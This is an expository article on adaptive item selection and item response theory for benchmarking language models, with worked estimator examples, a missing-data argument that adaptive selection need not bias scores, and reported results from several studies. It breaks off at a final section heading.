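# Adaptive item selection from prior ability estimates in evaluating language models

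## How an adaptive test of a language model works

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a rule for marking the answer right or wrong. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of human testing, call each question an item and the set an item bank. Evaluators usually give a model every item and report the share it gets right, called its full-benchmark accuracy. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate that running a large medical benchmark once can cost more than $1,000, and a developer tracking progress has to pay again for each new version. Much of that money goes to questions that add little information, because a strong model is nearly certain to get the easy ones right and a weak model is nearly certain to miss the hard ones.

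In an adaptive test, the evaluator keeps a running estimate of the model's ability, asks the item expected to make that estimate most precise, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until it is precise enough. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, separates the choice of the next item from the decision to stop. Both depend on what the evaluator currently believes about the model, so the evaluator needs some initial belief before the first answer. The main dispute about the method is whether such beliefs affect the score.

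Adaptive testing was first developed for people. Van der Linden and Glas (2010), in *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, trace it to the Binet–Simon intelligence test of 1905, in which the examiner chose questions to suit the examinee's apparent mental age and revised that estimate as the answers came in. Around 1970, Frederic Lord of Educational Testing Service in the United States worked out several schemes simple enough for pencil and paper, and David Weiss of the University of Minnesota added another in 1973. Owen (1969), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing*, instead used a normal distribution to represent what was known about an examinee's ability. He set the distribution before the first answer, updated it after each answer, and chose the next question to keep the expected squared error of the ability estimate small. Computers of the time could not do the exact calculations in real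 time, so he used approximations. The US armed forces' aptitude battery became adaptive in the mid-1980s, followed by the American nursing licence exam and the Graduate Record Examination.

### From a table of answers to item parameters

An adaptive test of a language model starts from a table of other models' answers. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes its table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, with more than 3,000 models and five benchmarks. The table shows which items are hard, which separate strong models from weak ones, and which are useless because nearly every model gets them right or because weak models do better on them than strong ones.

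Item response theory (IRT) is a family of formulas that condense the table. Each gives the chance P that a test-taker answers an item correctly. The test-taker gets a single number, the ability θ, and the item gets between one and three numbers of its own, the item parameters. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, an item has only a difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here, the chance that the language model answers an item correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

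Real items differ in how sharply they separate the able from the less able, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly when a = 2. When a = 0.5, the chance is only 62%, so the answer is weaker evidence about the model. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the Rasch model.

Then there is luck. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and the three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing rate c, a floor below which the chance never falls:

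P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Calibration means finding the item parameters that fit the table, and the models in the table are called the calibration models. In the simplest case, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, calculate an item's difficulty as log((1 − p)/p), where p is the calibration models' average score on the item. An item that 80% of them get right has difficulty −1.39, and one that 20% get right has difficulty +1.39.

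Response models with more parameters take more work to fit. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 102 language models, one fit per benchmark, using a simulation method that needs prior distributions for all the parameters. Li and colleagues used the three-parameter model. They first removed items that more than 95% of the language models got right and items whose results barely correlated with the models' total scores, so their adaptive test draws on only part of the original benchmark. The remaining bank was too large for a single fit, so they divided it into blocks of at least 100 items, fitted each block separately, and then put the blocks on a common scale, which was possible because every language model had answered every block.

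Even the plain Rasch model predicts answers fairly well. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted it to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on held-out answers. Its AUC averaged 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time. HELM, Stanford's software for running benchmarks, now includes their estimates of the questions' difficulty.

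The ability scale has no natural zero. Balkır and colleagues set zero at the average calibration model. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 language models on a Chinese medical item bank whose parameters came from more than 40,000 medical students. Zero on their scale is the ability of an average student near the end of medical school. A new benchmark has no table of item parameters yet. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), this rules out most adaptive methods for new benchmarks and for some safety-critical tasks, where evaluators want comprehensive coverage anyway.

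### How much an answer is worth

With the item parameters in hand, an evaluator can work out before asking a question how much its answer should narrow the ability estimate. The measure is Fisher information. Its general form is the squared slope of the P curve at the given ability, divided by P(1 − P). For the two-parameter model this comes to

I = a²P(1 − P)

and for the Rasch model to P(1 − P).

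The information from a Rasch item, P(1 − P), is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. So the best item is one the model has an even chance of getting right, which means its difficulty equals the model's ability. The information falls to 0.20 when difficulty and ability differ by one unit, to 0.10 at two units, and to 0.045 at three. A fixed benchmark is wasteful because items that are much too easy or too hard for the model provide little information.

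When an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, the information it gives is proportional to the square of its discrimination, a. An item with a = 2 then gives as much information as four items with a = 1, so a test that maximises information strongly favours highly discriminating items. Guessing reduces information because some correct answers are lucky. For an item with a = 1 at the same difficulty, a guessing rate of one in four cuts the information from 0.25 to 0.15.

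An item's information depends on θ, the model's ability, which the evaluator does not know, so the test computes the information at the current estimate of θ instead. Early in the test, that estimate can be far from the model's true ability, and the item that is most informative at the estimate may be a poor choice at the true ability. In the opening chapter of *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Pashley describe this as an old paradox of test theory that work on adaptive testing had largely ignored.

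### The loop

The standard procedure repeats a few operations until a stopping rule ends it.

1. Set a starting estimate. Li and colleagues use θ = 0, and so does *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies a Rasch test to repeated runs of a language-model agent. The opening question is then an item of about average difficulty. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests every model gets the same first item.
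2. Compute the Fisher information of every unasked item at the running estimate, and pick the highest. Li and colleagues draw at random from the five best, so that the test does not lean on the same few items.
3. Put the item to the model and mark the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the rule is met, and otherwise go back to the second step with the new estimate.

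Some stopping rules fix the number of items. Others end the test once the standard error of the ability estimate is low enough. Most systems compute this error as one divided by the square root of the summed information of the items asked. Zheng and colleagues stop at a standard error of 0.3. A Rasch item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so reaching 0.3 takes at least 45 items, even if every item's difficulty equals the model's ability. With items of discrimination 2, it takes at least 12. Li and colleagues also set a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

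Balkır and colleagues use a different stopping rule because they want to rank models. They test several models side by side and stop once the order of every neighbouring pair in the ranking is clear at a chosen level of confidence. Two models far apart in ability need few questions, which leaves the rest for models that are close.

The share of right answers in an adaptive test is almost uninformative by itself, because the test keeps selecting items that the model has about an even chance of getting right. A weak model answering easy questions and a strong model answering hard ones can both finish near 50%. The ability estimate therefore serves as the score. An evaluator who wants full-benchmark accuracy has to reconstruct it from the ability estimate and the item parameters, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* does.

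### Four ways to estimate ability

The fourth step of the loop requires choosing an estimator. Four are in common use, and their estimates can differ considerably after only a few answers.

Maximum likelihood picks the ability under which the observed answers were most probable. Writing u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one, it is the θ that maximises

L(θ) = ∏ P^u (1 − P)^(1−u)

where the product runs over the items asked so far. It needs no prior belief about the model. It also fails at the start of every test. After one right answer, or ten right answers and no wrong ones, a higher θ always makes the record more probable, and the estimate runs off to infinity.

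The usual remedy is a scoring prior, a probability distribution over ability that the evaluator adopts before seeing any answers. Multiplying it by L(θ) and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, which represents the evaluator's belief after seeing the answers. The *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate is the mode of the posterior, and the *expected a posteriori* (EAP) estimate is its mean. Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, argued for using the mean in adaptive tests. The mean gives a plausible value after every response and is steadier than the mode when there are few answers. No other estimator has a smaller average squared error over the population that the prior describes. However, for a single test-taker far from the centre of the prior, both estimates are biased towards that centre.

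Warm (1985), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of ability in item response theory*, addressed a different fault, the systematic error of maximum likelihood in tests of finite length. He removed the largest part of this error by multiplying L(θ) by a weight before maximizing it. For the Rasch and two-parameter models, the weight is the square root of the test's total Fisher information. The estimate stays finite even when all the answers are right or all are wrong, as Partchev notes for his software version in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability*. The weight acts mathematically as a prior, but it comes from the items, not from prior beliefs about the model under test.

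Published systems mix these parts freely.

| Test | Response model | Source of calibration answers | Estimator | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Two-parameter | 102 language models | MAP | Fixed length, or standard error |
| Li and colleagues | Three-parameter | More than 3,000 language models | EAP | Standard error, 30 to 500 items |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two-parameter | More than 40,000 medical students | EAP, standard normal prior | Standard error of 0.3 |
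| Balkır and colleagues | One-parameter, for continuous scores | 17 language models at four temperature settings | Bayesian updating from a wide normal prior | Neighbouring ranks settled, or budget spent |

The prior is easy to miss in such papers. Hofmann and colleagues give the plain likelihood as the formula for their score and introduce the prior only in the next sentences, where they name MAP as the estimator. Li and colleagues score the adaptive test with EAP but check those scores against whole-bank abilities computed with Warm's method. Their two sets of scores therefore differ in the estimator as well as in the number of items.

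### A short test by hand

Take a bank of Rasch items with every difficulty on offer, a standard normal scoring prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the MAP estimator. With this prior the posterior mode obeys a simple rule:

θ = (number of right answers) − (sum of P over the items asked, computed at that same θ)

The ability estimate θ equals the number of correct answers minus the number expected from a model of ability θ. Because θ appears on both sides of this equation, solving for it takes trial and error.

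The starting estimate is 0, so the most informative item has difficulty 0. The model answers it correctly. A model at θ = 0.40 has a 60% chance of answering this item correctly, so the surplus is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which equals θ. The estimate therefore moves from 0 to about 0.40.

The next item has difficulty 0.4, and the model gets it right too. The estimate rises to about 0.74. At that ability, the model's chances on the two items are 68% and 58%, so the surplus of right answers over the expected number is 2 − 1.26 = 0.74, which balances the prior's pull toward zero. The second right answer moves the estimate less than the first did, 0.34 against 0.40, even though the question was harder, because the prior's pull grows as the estimate gets further from zero.

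The third item has difficulty 0.74, and the model fails it. The ability estimate drops back to about 0.45. By the formula above, the standard error is still 1.17, which is larger than the spread of the prior, so the test needs many more items.

The other estimators give different readings of the same answers:

| Answers so far | Maximum likelihood | MAP | EAP | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at difficulty 0 | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
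| Right at 0, right at 0.4, wrong at 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

With only three answers, the gap between 0.45 and 1.09 is mostly due to the standard normal prior, and a longer test narrows it. The choice of estimator also affects which questions are selected. If Warm's method had been used for the running estimate, the second question would have had a difficulty of 1.10 instead of 0.4.

### Where the evaluator's belief comes in

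Prior beliefs can affect this test through the starting estimate, the scoring prior and the item parameters. The starting estimate and the scoring prior are separate choices, though papers tend to conflate them because the estimate and the prior's mean are both usually zero. Zheng and colleagues draw the first item at random, so they have effectively no starting estimate, but they score with a standard normal prior. An evaluator could also start with hard questions, guessing that the model is strong, and then score it by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

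The starting estimate determines the first questions. If the evaluator had started at 1 instead of 0 and changed nothing else, the first item would have had difficulty 1. A right answer would then have put the MAP estimate at 0.60 and a wrong one at −0.23, compared with 0.40 and −0.40 when starting at 0. Both estimates are higher because a right answer to a harder item is stronger evidence of high ability, and a wrong answer is weaker evidence of low ability. A bad starting estimate wastes questions, but van der Linden and Pashley consider this a serious problem only in short tests of about ten items. They expect the estimate to recover in tests of more than 20 to 30 items.

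The scoring prior directly affects the score. If a model correctly answers an item of difficulty 0, the MAP estimate is 0.40 with the prior centred at 0 and 1.23 with the prior centred at 1.

Item parameters are estimates from a particular set of earlier test-takers, but the test treats them as known. Zhang and Lu (2007), in *Refinement of a Bias-Correction Procedure for the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, warn that conclusions about ability can mislead when the analyst ignores the uncertainty in item parameters. If the item of difficulty 0 had been entered in the bank with a difficulty of 0.5, the first right answer would have produced an ability estimate of 0.50, and nothing in the test itself would have revealed the mistake. An adaptive test is also more exposed to such mistakes than a random sample of items, because it selects items that look informative, and some look informative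 only because of calibration errors.

Each of these beliefs may change only the number of items needed to reach a given precision, or it may also change the conclusion about the model. The starting estimate seems the least likely of the three to change the conclusion. There is a proof that, under stated conditions, the analysis can ignore how questions were chosen if the choice was based on past answers. The scoring prior and the item parameters stay in the formula for the score however the evaluator picked the questions. Do they still affect the score much once the model has answered 40 questions, or 400?

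## Why choosing questions from past answers need not bias the score

An adaptive test chooses each model's questions based on its earlier answers, so strong and weak models get different questions. This need not bias the score. In the probability of everything the test recorded, the part that describes the choice of questions does not involve the model's ability.

### Separating the choices from the answers

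The record of a test lists the items the evaluator asked, in order, and the model's answer to each. Write i for the item asked at step k, u for the answer, scored 1 or 0 as before, and h for the history, meaning all the items and answers before that step. Two things happen at each step. The evaluator picks an item, with some probability s(i | h). The model then answers it, correctly with probability P(θ), which comes from the response model. Multiplying the probabilities of all these events gives the probability of the whole record:

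Pr(record | θ) = ∏ s(i | h) × ∏ P(θ)^u (1 − P(θ))^(1−u)

Both products run over the steps of the test, the first multiplying the selection terms and the second the answer terms. If the evaluator always picks the most informative item, every selection term equals 1, because the history determines the choice. Li and colleagues draw at random from the five most informative items, so each of their selection terms is 1/5. θ appears in neither case, because the evaluator uses the running estimate of ability, which is calculated from the history. The true ability can influence the choice only through answers already recorded.

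Call the first product S and the second A(θ). To compare two candidate abilities, the evaluator divides the probability of the record under one by its probability under the other:

S·A(θ₁) / S·A(θ₂) = A(θ₁) / A(θ₂)

S cancels. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the same estimate with or without it, since multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its peak. With a scoring prior π(θ), the posterior distribution is

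π(θ)·S·A(θ) / ∫ π(t)·S·A(t) dt = π(θ)·A(θ) / ∫ π(t)·A(t) dt

and S cancels again, so the MAP and EAP estimates do not depend on it either. What remains, A(θ), is exactly the likelihood that a fixed test would have produced with the same items and the same answers. The prior π(θ) does not cancel.

The argument also extends to testing several models at once. Balkır and colleagues decide which model to question next by comparing neighbours in a ranking, so one model's answers affect another's questions. The history is then the shared record of all the models, and the selection terms still do not depend on the models' abilities.

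### A test of two questions

Suppose a Rasch test has two items, and the first has difficulty 0. After a right answer the evaluator gives an item of difficulty +1, and after a wrong answer one of difficulty −1. A model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering the first item correctly, a 27% chance on the harder item and a 73% chance on the easier one. There are four possible records. The first answer determines the second item, so every selection term is 1 and the probability of each record is the product of its two answer terms. For a right answer followed by a wrong one, that is 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.366, where 0.731 is the chance of missing the harder item.

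| Answers | Probability at ability 0 | Probability at ability 1 | Share right | Maximum likelihood | MAP, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 0, right at +1 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 100% | Infinite | 0.84 |
| Right at 0, wrong at +1 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Wrong at 0, right at −1 | 0.366 | 0.237 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| Wrong at 0, wrong at −1 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0% | Minus infinite | −0.84 |

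The two middle records account for 73% of all tests at ability 0. They have the same percentage correct, although in one the model missed a hard question and in the other an average one. Percentage correct also shrinks the differences between models. A model of ability 1 would get 73% of difficulty-0 questions right but averages 67% on this test, because each right answer leads to a harder question.

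The likelihood does not have this fault, because it takes into account the difficulty of each item answered. A right answer to an item of difficulty 0 followed by a wrong answer to one of difficulty +1 is equally probable at abilities 0 and 1, so that record favours neither. A wrong answer at difficulty 0 followed by a right answer at −1 favours ability 0 over ability 1 by about 1.5 to 1. In a fixed Rasch test, the number of right answers contains everything the answers reveal about ability, which may be why percentage correct feels safe. Eggen and Verhelst (2011) show in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* that this property holds only for a given set of items. When the items vary between test-takers, the analyst also needs to know which items each one had.

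### Two evaluators with different starting estimates

Suppose a second evaluator expects the model to be strong and starts at difficulty 1 instead of 0, moving up one unit after a right answer and down one after a wrong answer, as before. The model can answer the item at difficulty 0 but not the one at difficulty 1. The first evaluator asks the item at 0 and gets a right answer, then asks the item at 1 and gets a wrong one. The second evaluator gets the same two answers in the opposite order. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each answer, so the order doesn't affect it. Both evaluators therefore estimate the model's ability as 0.50 by maximum likelihood, or 0.16 by MAP if they use the same standard normal prior for scoring.

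The two tests would usually finish with different items and somewhat different scores, as two fixed tests would. Each likelihood is still correct for its own record, but a bad starting estimate reduces precision. For a model of ability 0, the test that starts at 0 provides 0.447 units of Fisher information over its two items, and the test that starts at 1 provides 0.408 on average, about 9% less.

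Both likelihoods are valid in a precise sense. At any ability, the probabilities of all possible records add up to 1, whichever item comes first. Some records may be at least 20 times as probable under a particular wrong ability as under the true one. The total probability of all such records is at most 1 under the wrong ability, so it is at most 1/20 under the true one. This limit holds however the questions are chosen, as long as the choice depends only on the recorded answers.

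### Unasked questions as missing data

This result is a case of a more general one in statistics, about when an analyst may ignore the reason data are missing. The model would have given some answer to every item in the bank, but we see only its answers to the items that an adaptive test selects. The rest are missing data.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions for analyses that use the likelihood or a Bayesian posterior. The data must be "missing at random", and the parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from the parameters under study. He proved that no weaker general conditions guarantee a correct answer.

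Data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a strict rule. Under the definition Eggen and Verhelst give, the chance of a given pattern of gaps may depend on the answers the analyst has, but not on the answers the analyst lacks. An adaptive test meets this condition because the evaluator asks the item at +1 in response to a recorded right answer, and would do so whatever the model might have said to the item at −1. An adaptive test does not meet the stronger condition, "missing completely at random", which requires that the gaps not depend on the recorded answers either.

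Distinctness means that every possible value of one set of parameters can occur with every possible value of the other. The selection parameters are settings such as the starting estimate or the number of top items from which the evaluator draws, and any of these could be used with a model of any ability.

Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied Rubin's conditions to educational tests. They asked whether an analyst can ignore why answers are missing when a test is adaptive, when it has a time limit, when examinees skip questions, and when examinees choose which questions to answer. According to van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, Mislevy and Wu's theorem on adaptive tests states that answers to unasked questions are missing at random but not completely at random. The theorem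 assumes the item parameters are known and applies only to the ability estimate.

A student who skips the questions she expects to get wrong violates the condition, because which answers are missing depends on what they would have been. Scoring only the questions she answered would overstate her ability. An adaptive test differs because the examiner chooses which questions to leave out, based on the answers the student has already given.

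### The claim that adaptive data are missing not at random

Wang, Jiao and Xiang (2013) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Nonignorable Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Test*, a conference paper from NWEA, an American maker of school tests. They state that the missing data in an adaptive test are missing not at random. They reason that data are missing not at random when the gaps are related to a latent variable such as ability, and in an adaptive test able students are not given easy items while weak students are not given hard ones.

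The gaps are related to ability. In the two-item test, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of being given the harder second question, against 50% for a model of ability 0. But among models that got the first question right, all are given the harder question, whatever their ability. Ability is related to the gaps only through the recorded answer, so the relation disappears once the analyst takes that answer into account. Rubin's condition concerns this comparison among models with the same recorded answer. It holds even if the analyst counts ability among the missing data, as Eggen and Verhelst do when they estimate item parameters. The simulation by Wang and colleagues also meets the condition, because they select items whose location is within 0.2 of a provisional ability estimate calculated from the answers so far.

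They advise against judging item fit in adaptive tests by the rules for fixed tests, and this advice is better founded than the label. Item-fit statistics compare how often test-takers of a given ability answered an item correctly with how often the response model predicts they would. In one of their simulated adaptive tests, with 20 questions from a bank of 100, they could compute one such statistic for only 53% of the items. Their advice makes sense even though the data are missing at random, because these statistics rely on more than the likelihood.

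A test of several abilities might choose coding questions partly from a model's answers to maths questions, because the two skills are correlated. If that correlation is fixed in advance, it is part of the selection rule, so the selection terms in the factorisation still cancel, provided the evaluator keeps the maths answers in the analysis and models both abilities. Han and Guo (2014), in *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption on Full-Information Maximum Likelihood Method*, accept that tests of a single ability meet the missing-at-random condition but doubt that tests of several abilities do. They simulated 10,000 test-takers with two correlated abilities, gave each 30 items out of 300, and found larger errors in the item parameters than with randomly chosen items. Those errors may instead arise because adaptive selection gives each item answers from a narrow range of abilities,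 which makes its parameters harder to estimate. The doubt does apply when an evaluator chooses coding questions from the maths answers and then scores the coding answers alone.

### An apparent conflict with local independence

Item response theory assumes local independence, meaning that once ability is fixed, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. This assumption justifies multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers together. Adaptive selection appears to break it, because earlier answers determine which item comes next.

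Look again at a model of ability 0, and suppose it was asked the items at 0 and +1. The formula for a fixed test allows four pairs of answers to these two items:

- right and right, 0.134
- right and wrong, 0.366
- wrong and right, 0.134
- wrong and wrong, 0.366

But in the adaptive test the last two outcomes cannot happen, because a model gets the item at +1 only if it answered the first item correctly. Knowing which items a model faced therefore reveals its first answer. Among models of ability 0 that faced this pair, 27% got both right and 73% got only the first right, exactly double the probabilities that the formula gives.

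Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolve the paradox by adding notation for the selection of items. The probability of a record then has two factors. One concerns selection and does not contain the test-taker's ability, and the other is a product over the items, much as in a fixed test. In the example, 0.366 is the probability that the evaluator asks these two items and gets these answers, not the probability of the answers among models that faced this pair of items. Under this reading the formula is right, and the probabilities of the adaptive test's four possible records add up to 1.

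The distinction affects scoring. Suppose an analyst uses the probability of the answers given the pair of items, which is 0.731 for right and then wrong. At any given ability, this probability is just the chance of a wrong answer to the item at +1. The pair of items already implies that the first answer was right, so the calculation ignores that answer as evidence that the model can answer an average question. The likelihood of the whole record keeps that evidence.

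### What happens over repeated tests

Rubin's conditions for the likelihood are not sufficient for every statistical inference. A p-value, or a claim that an interval contains the true ability in 95% of tests, depends on all the records a test might have produced. For these inferences, Rubin also required that the observed data be "observed at random", which together with the first condition amounts to missing completely at random. Adaptive tests do not meet this requirement because they choose questions based on earlier answers.

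One evaluator runs a fixed test with items at 0 and +1, another runs the adaptive two-item test, and both record a right answer followed by a wrong one. Their likelihoods and scores are identical, but their p-values differ. The p-value here is the probability that a model of ability 0 would score at least this high. In the fixed test, any record with at least one right answer scores that high, which happens 63% of the time. In the adaptive test, a model must get the first item right to score that high, which happens 50% of the time.

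Van Rijn and colleagues study this problem in tests that adapt after each block of questions. In their smallest example, the answer to the first item determines which of two others comes next, so only four patterns of answers can occur. If the examiner drew two of the three items at random, twelve patterns would be possible. They show that a standard check for leftover dependence between pairs of items goes wrong on adaptive data because it compares the observed counts with those expected from the wrong set of possible patterns. After they adjusted the check for the routing rules, its false-alarm rate in simulations was satisfactory. An evaluator who ran the unadjusted check on an adaptive test of a language model could wrongly conclude that the response model had failed.

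Eggen and Verhelst caution that Rubin's conditions justify estimating ability by maximizing the likelihood, but that a separate proof is needed to show that the estimate approaches the true ability as the test gets longer and that its errors follow a normal distribution.

### A proof for long tests

*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) studies a Rasch test that chooses each item from past answers. The test begins with harder and harder items until the first wrong answer, or easier and easier ones until the first right answer, so that the maximum likelihood estimate is finite. Each later item has a difficulty equal to the current estimate. If items of every difficulty are available, the estimate converges to the true ability with probability 1. After n items, its error is approximately normal with variance 4/n, which gives a standard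 error of about 0.32 after 40 items and 0.10 after 400. No design can do better with Rasch items, since even an evaluator who knew the ability in advance and matched every item to it would get the same variance.

The proof uses the difference between each answer, scored 1 or 0, and the model's true chance of getting that item right. Given everything that has happened so far in the test, this difference averages zero for any item the evaluator might pick. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, the standard mathematical model of a fair game, in which no system of betting on past results yields an expected profit. As the test continues, the total becomes negligible compared with the accumulated Fisher information, so the estimate approaches the true ability. In a short test, the estimate can still be biased.

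For the two-parameter model, Chang and Ying also require the items' discriminations to stay between fixed limits. In their example without such limits, the test starts well below the true ability and the kth item has discrimination k³. With some positive probability, the model answers an early run of questions wrong and every later one right, yet the estimate always stays more than one unit too low. A right answer to an extremely discriminating item shows that ability is above the item's difficulty but gives almost no information about how far above, so the estimate rises in tiny steps.

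Although no real item bank has discriminations that grow without limit, Chang and Ying conclude that less discriminating items belong at the start of a test and more discriminating ones later, when the ability estimate is close to the true value. Selection by maximum Fisher information tends to do the reverse. Their theorem does not cover that rule directly, because it applies to selection that matches only an item's difficulty to the current estimate and leaves the choice of discrimination open. For the three-parameter model, they also had to replace the likelihood equation, which can have more than one solution, with an approximation that has only one.

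All three of Chang and Ying's theorems assume an unlimited supply of items, while a benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand. Chang and Ying regard the theory as guidance and say that practitioners will always need simulations to check their own designs. The selection terms, by contrast, cancel exactly after any number of questions.

### What the argument needs

The argument depends on these conditions, and an evaluator can check most of them by looking at how the test ran.

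1. The evaluator chooses items using only recorded answers, settings fixed before the test, and random draws that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Choosing items from outside information about the model requires a separate analysis.

2. The final score includes every answer that affected the choice of items. Suppose an evaluator uses the first item as a warm-up and then discards it. A model that gets the item at 0 right and the item at +1 wrong now has a MAP estimate of −0.23 instead of 0.16. A model that gets the item at 0 wrong and the item at −1 right has 0.23 instead of −0.16. The weaker record has overtaken the stronger one.

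3. No answer is missing for a reason connected with what the answer would have been. If an agent tends to crash on tasks that it would have failed anyway, and the evaluator drops the crashed runs, the remaining record overstates the agent's ability.

4. The model's chance of answering an item depends only on its ability and on the item, and not on the questions that came before. An evaluator can help to ensure this by putting each question to the language model in a fresh conversation. If earlier questions and answers remain in the prompt, the model may learn from them or copy their mistakes, and the order of the items starts to matter.

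5. The decision to stop also depends only on the recorded answers. It then adds one more factor without θ, which cancels like the others, although a stopping rule can still affect how often the reported interval contains the true ability.

6. The response model and its item parameters are correct. If the bank lists an item at the wrong difficulty, the selection terms still cancel, but the answer terms that remain are wrong.

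## What adaptive tests of language models have achieved

Several groups have compared adaptive tests of language models with random samples of the same number of questions. The adaptive tests usually measure better, but the margin depends heavily on the benchmark and the test's length. An adaptive test is worth the trouble only if it has this advantage, because an evaluator can also get valid scores from random questions, without keeping a running estimate of ability.

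### Separating the scoring from the selection

Adaptive tests choose questions to suit the model and report an IRT score instead of percentage correct, so either change could account for an improvement. Hofmann and colleagues separated the two in tests of models during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this phase and want to know whether each is better than the last.

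The experiment covered 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs, for models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. Every checkpoint answered six benchmarks: ARC Challenge (school science), GSM8K (maths word problems), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods). None of the 102 calibration models came from the same families as the six tested models.

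Hofmann and colleagues compared accuracy on randomly chosen items, an IRT score on randomly chosen items, and the full adaptive test. They used two main measures, and lower is better on both. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that tests the same skill. They paired ARC with MMLU and HellaSwag with WinoGrande, so this measure excludes GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Total variation is the sum of every rise and fall in the score between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run, so a score that only rose would get about 1.

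| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance | Random items, IRT score | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance | Adaptive test | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Total variation | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Total variation | Random items, IRT score | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
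| Total variation | Adaptive test | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from IRT scoring. With 10 items, the scoring reduces the distance by 5.9 ranks and adaptive selection reduces it by another 4.0. With 100 items, the reductions are 6.3 and 1.9, and with 500 items, selection reduces it by only another 0.1. Selection should help less on longer tests, because a long random sample already includes many of the informative questions that an adaptive test would pick.

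Adaptive selection reduced the noise between checkpoints much more than IRT scoring did. With 100 items, IRT scoring lowered average total variation from 19.8 to 17.8, while adaptive selection lowered it to 6.1. The small gain from scoring depended on MMLU, where total variation fell from 49.7 to 20.8. Across the other five benchmarks, the average rose from 13.8 to 17.2, with noisier scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Adaptive selection gave the lowest total variation on all six benchmarks.

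Madaan and colleagues had earlier found that short benchmarks built with IRT made scores noisier, and they wrote of IRT's "false promise". Hofmann and colleagues confirm the finding for tinyBenchmarks, a fixed selection of 100 items per benchmark. Its total variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the noise to the fixed selection, because an adaptive test with the same number of items had a total variation of 6.1.

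They also report that 500 adaptively chosen items beat accuracy on the full benchmark, with a rank distance of 8.3 against 9.1 and a total variation of 4.9 against 23.8. The total variation comparison is suspect, because full-benchmark accuracy was noisier than accuracy on 500 random items (23.8 against 10.2), although asking more questions should reduce sampling noise. The likely cause is the measure, which divides by the net change over the run and so becomes enormous whenever a model finishes close to where it began. The difference between the two IRT methods is easier to trust because they share a scale.

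Part of the benefit of adaptive selection comes from avoiding bad questions. Hofmann and colleagues counted the mislabelled questions in 100-question tests, using a set of MMLU questions that other researchers had checked for labelling errors. Random tests contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive tests. A question with a wrong answer key tends to separate strong models from weak ones poorly, so it gets a low discrimination value in calibration and adaptive selection seldom picks it.

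Li and colleagues found that IRT scoring ranked models more consistently than accuracy did, even without adaptive selection. They repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves and compared the model rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation between halves was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for IRT ability. On HellaSwag, it rose only from 0.994 to 0.996. The gain was larger between related benchmarks, with rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions correlating at 0.504 by accuracy and 0.738 by ability.

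### How many questions an adaptive test saves

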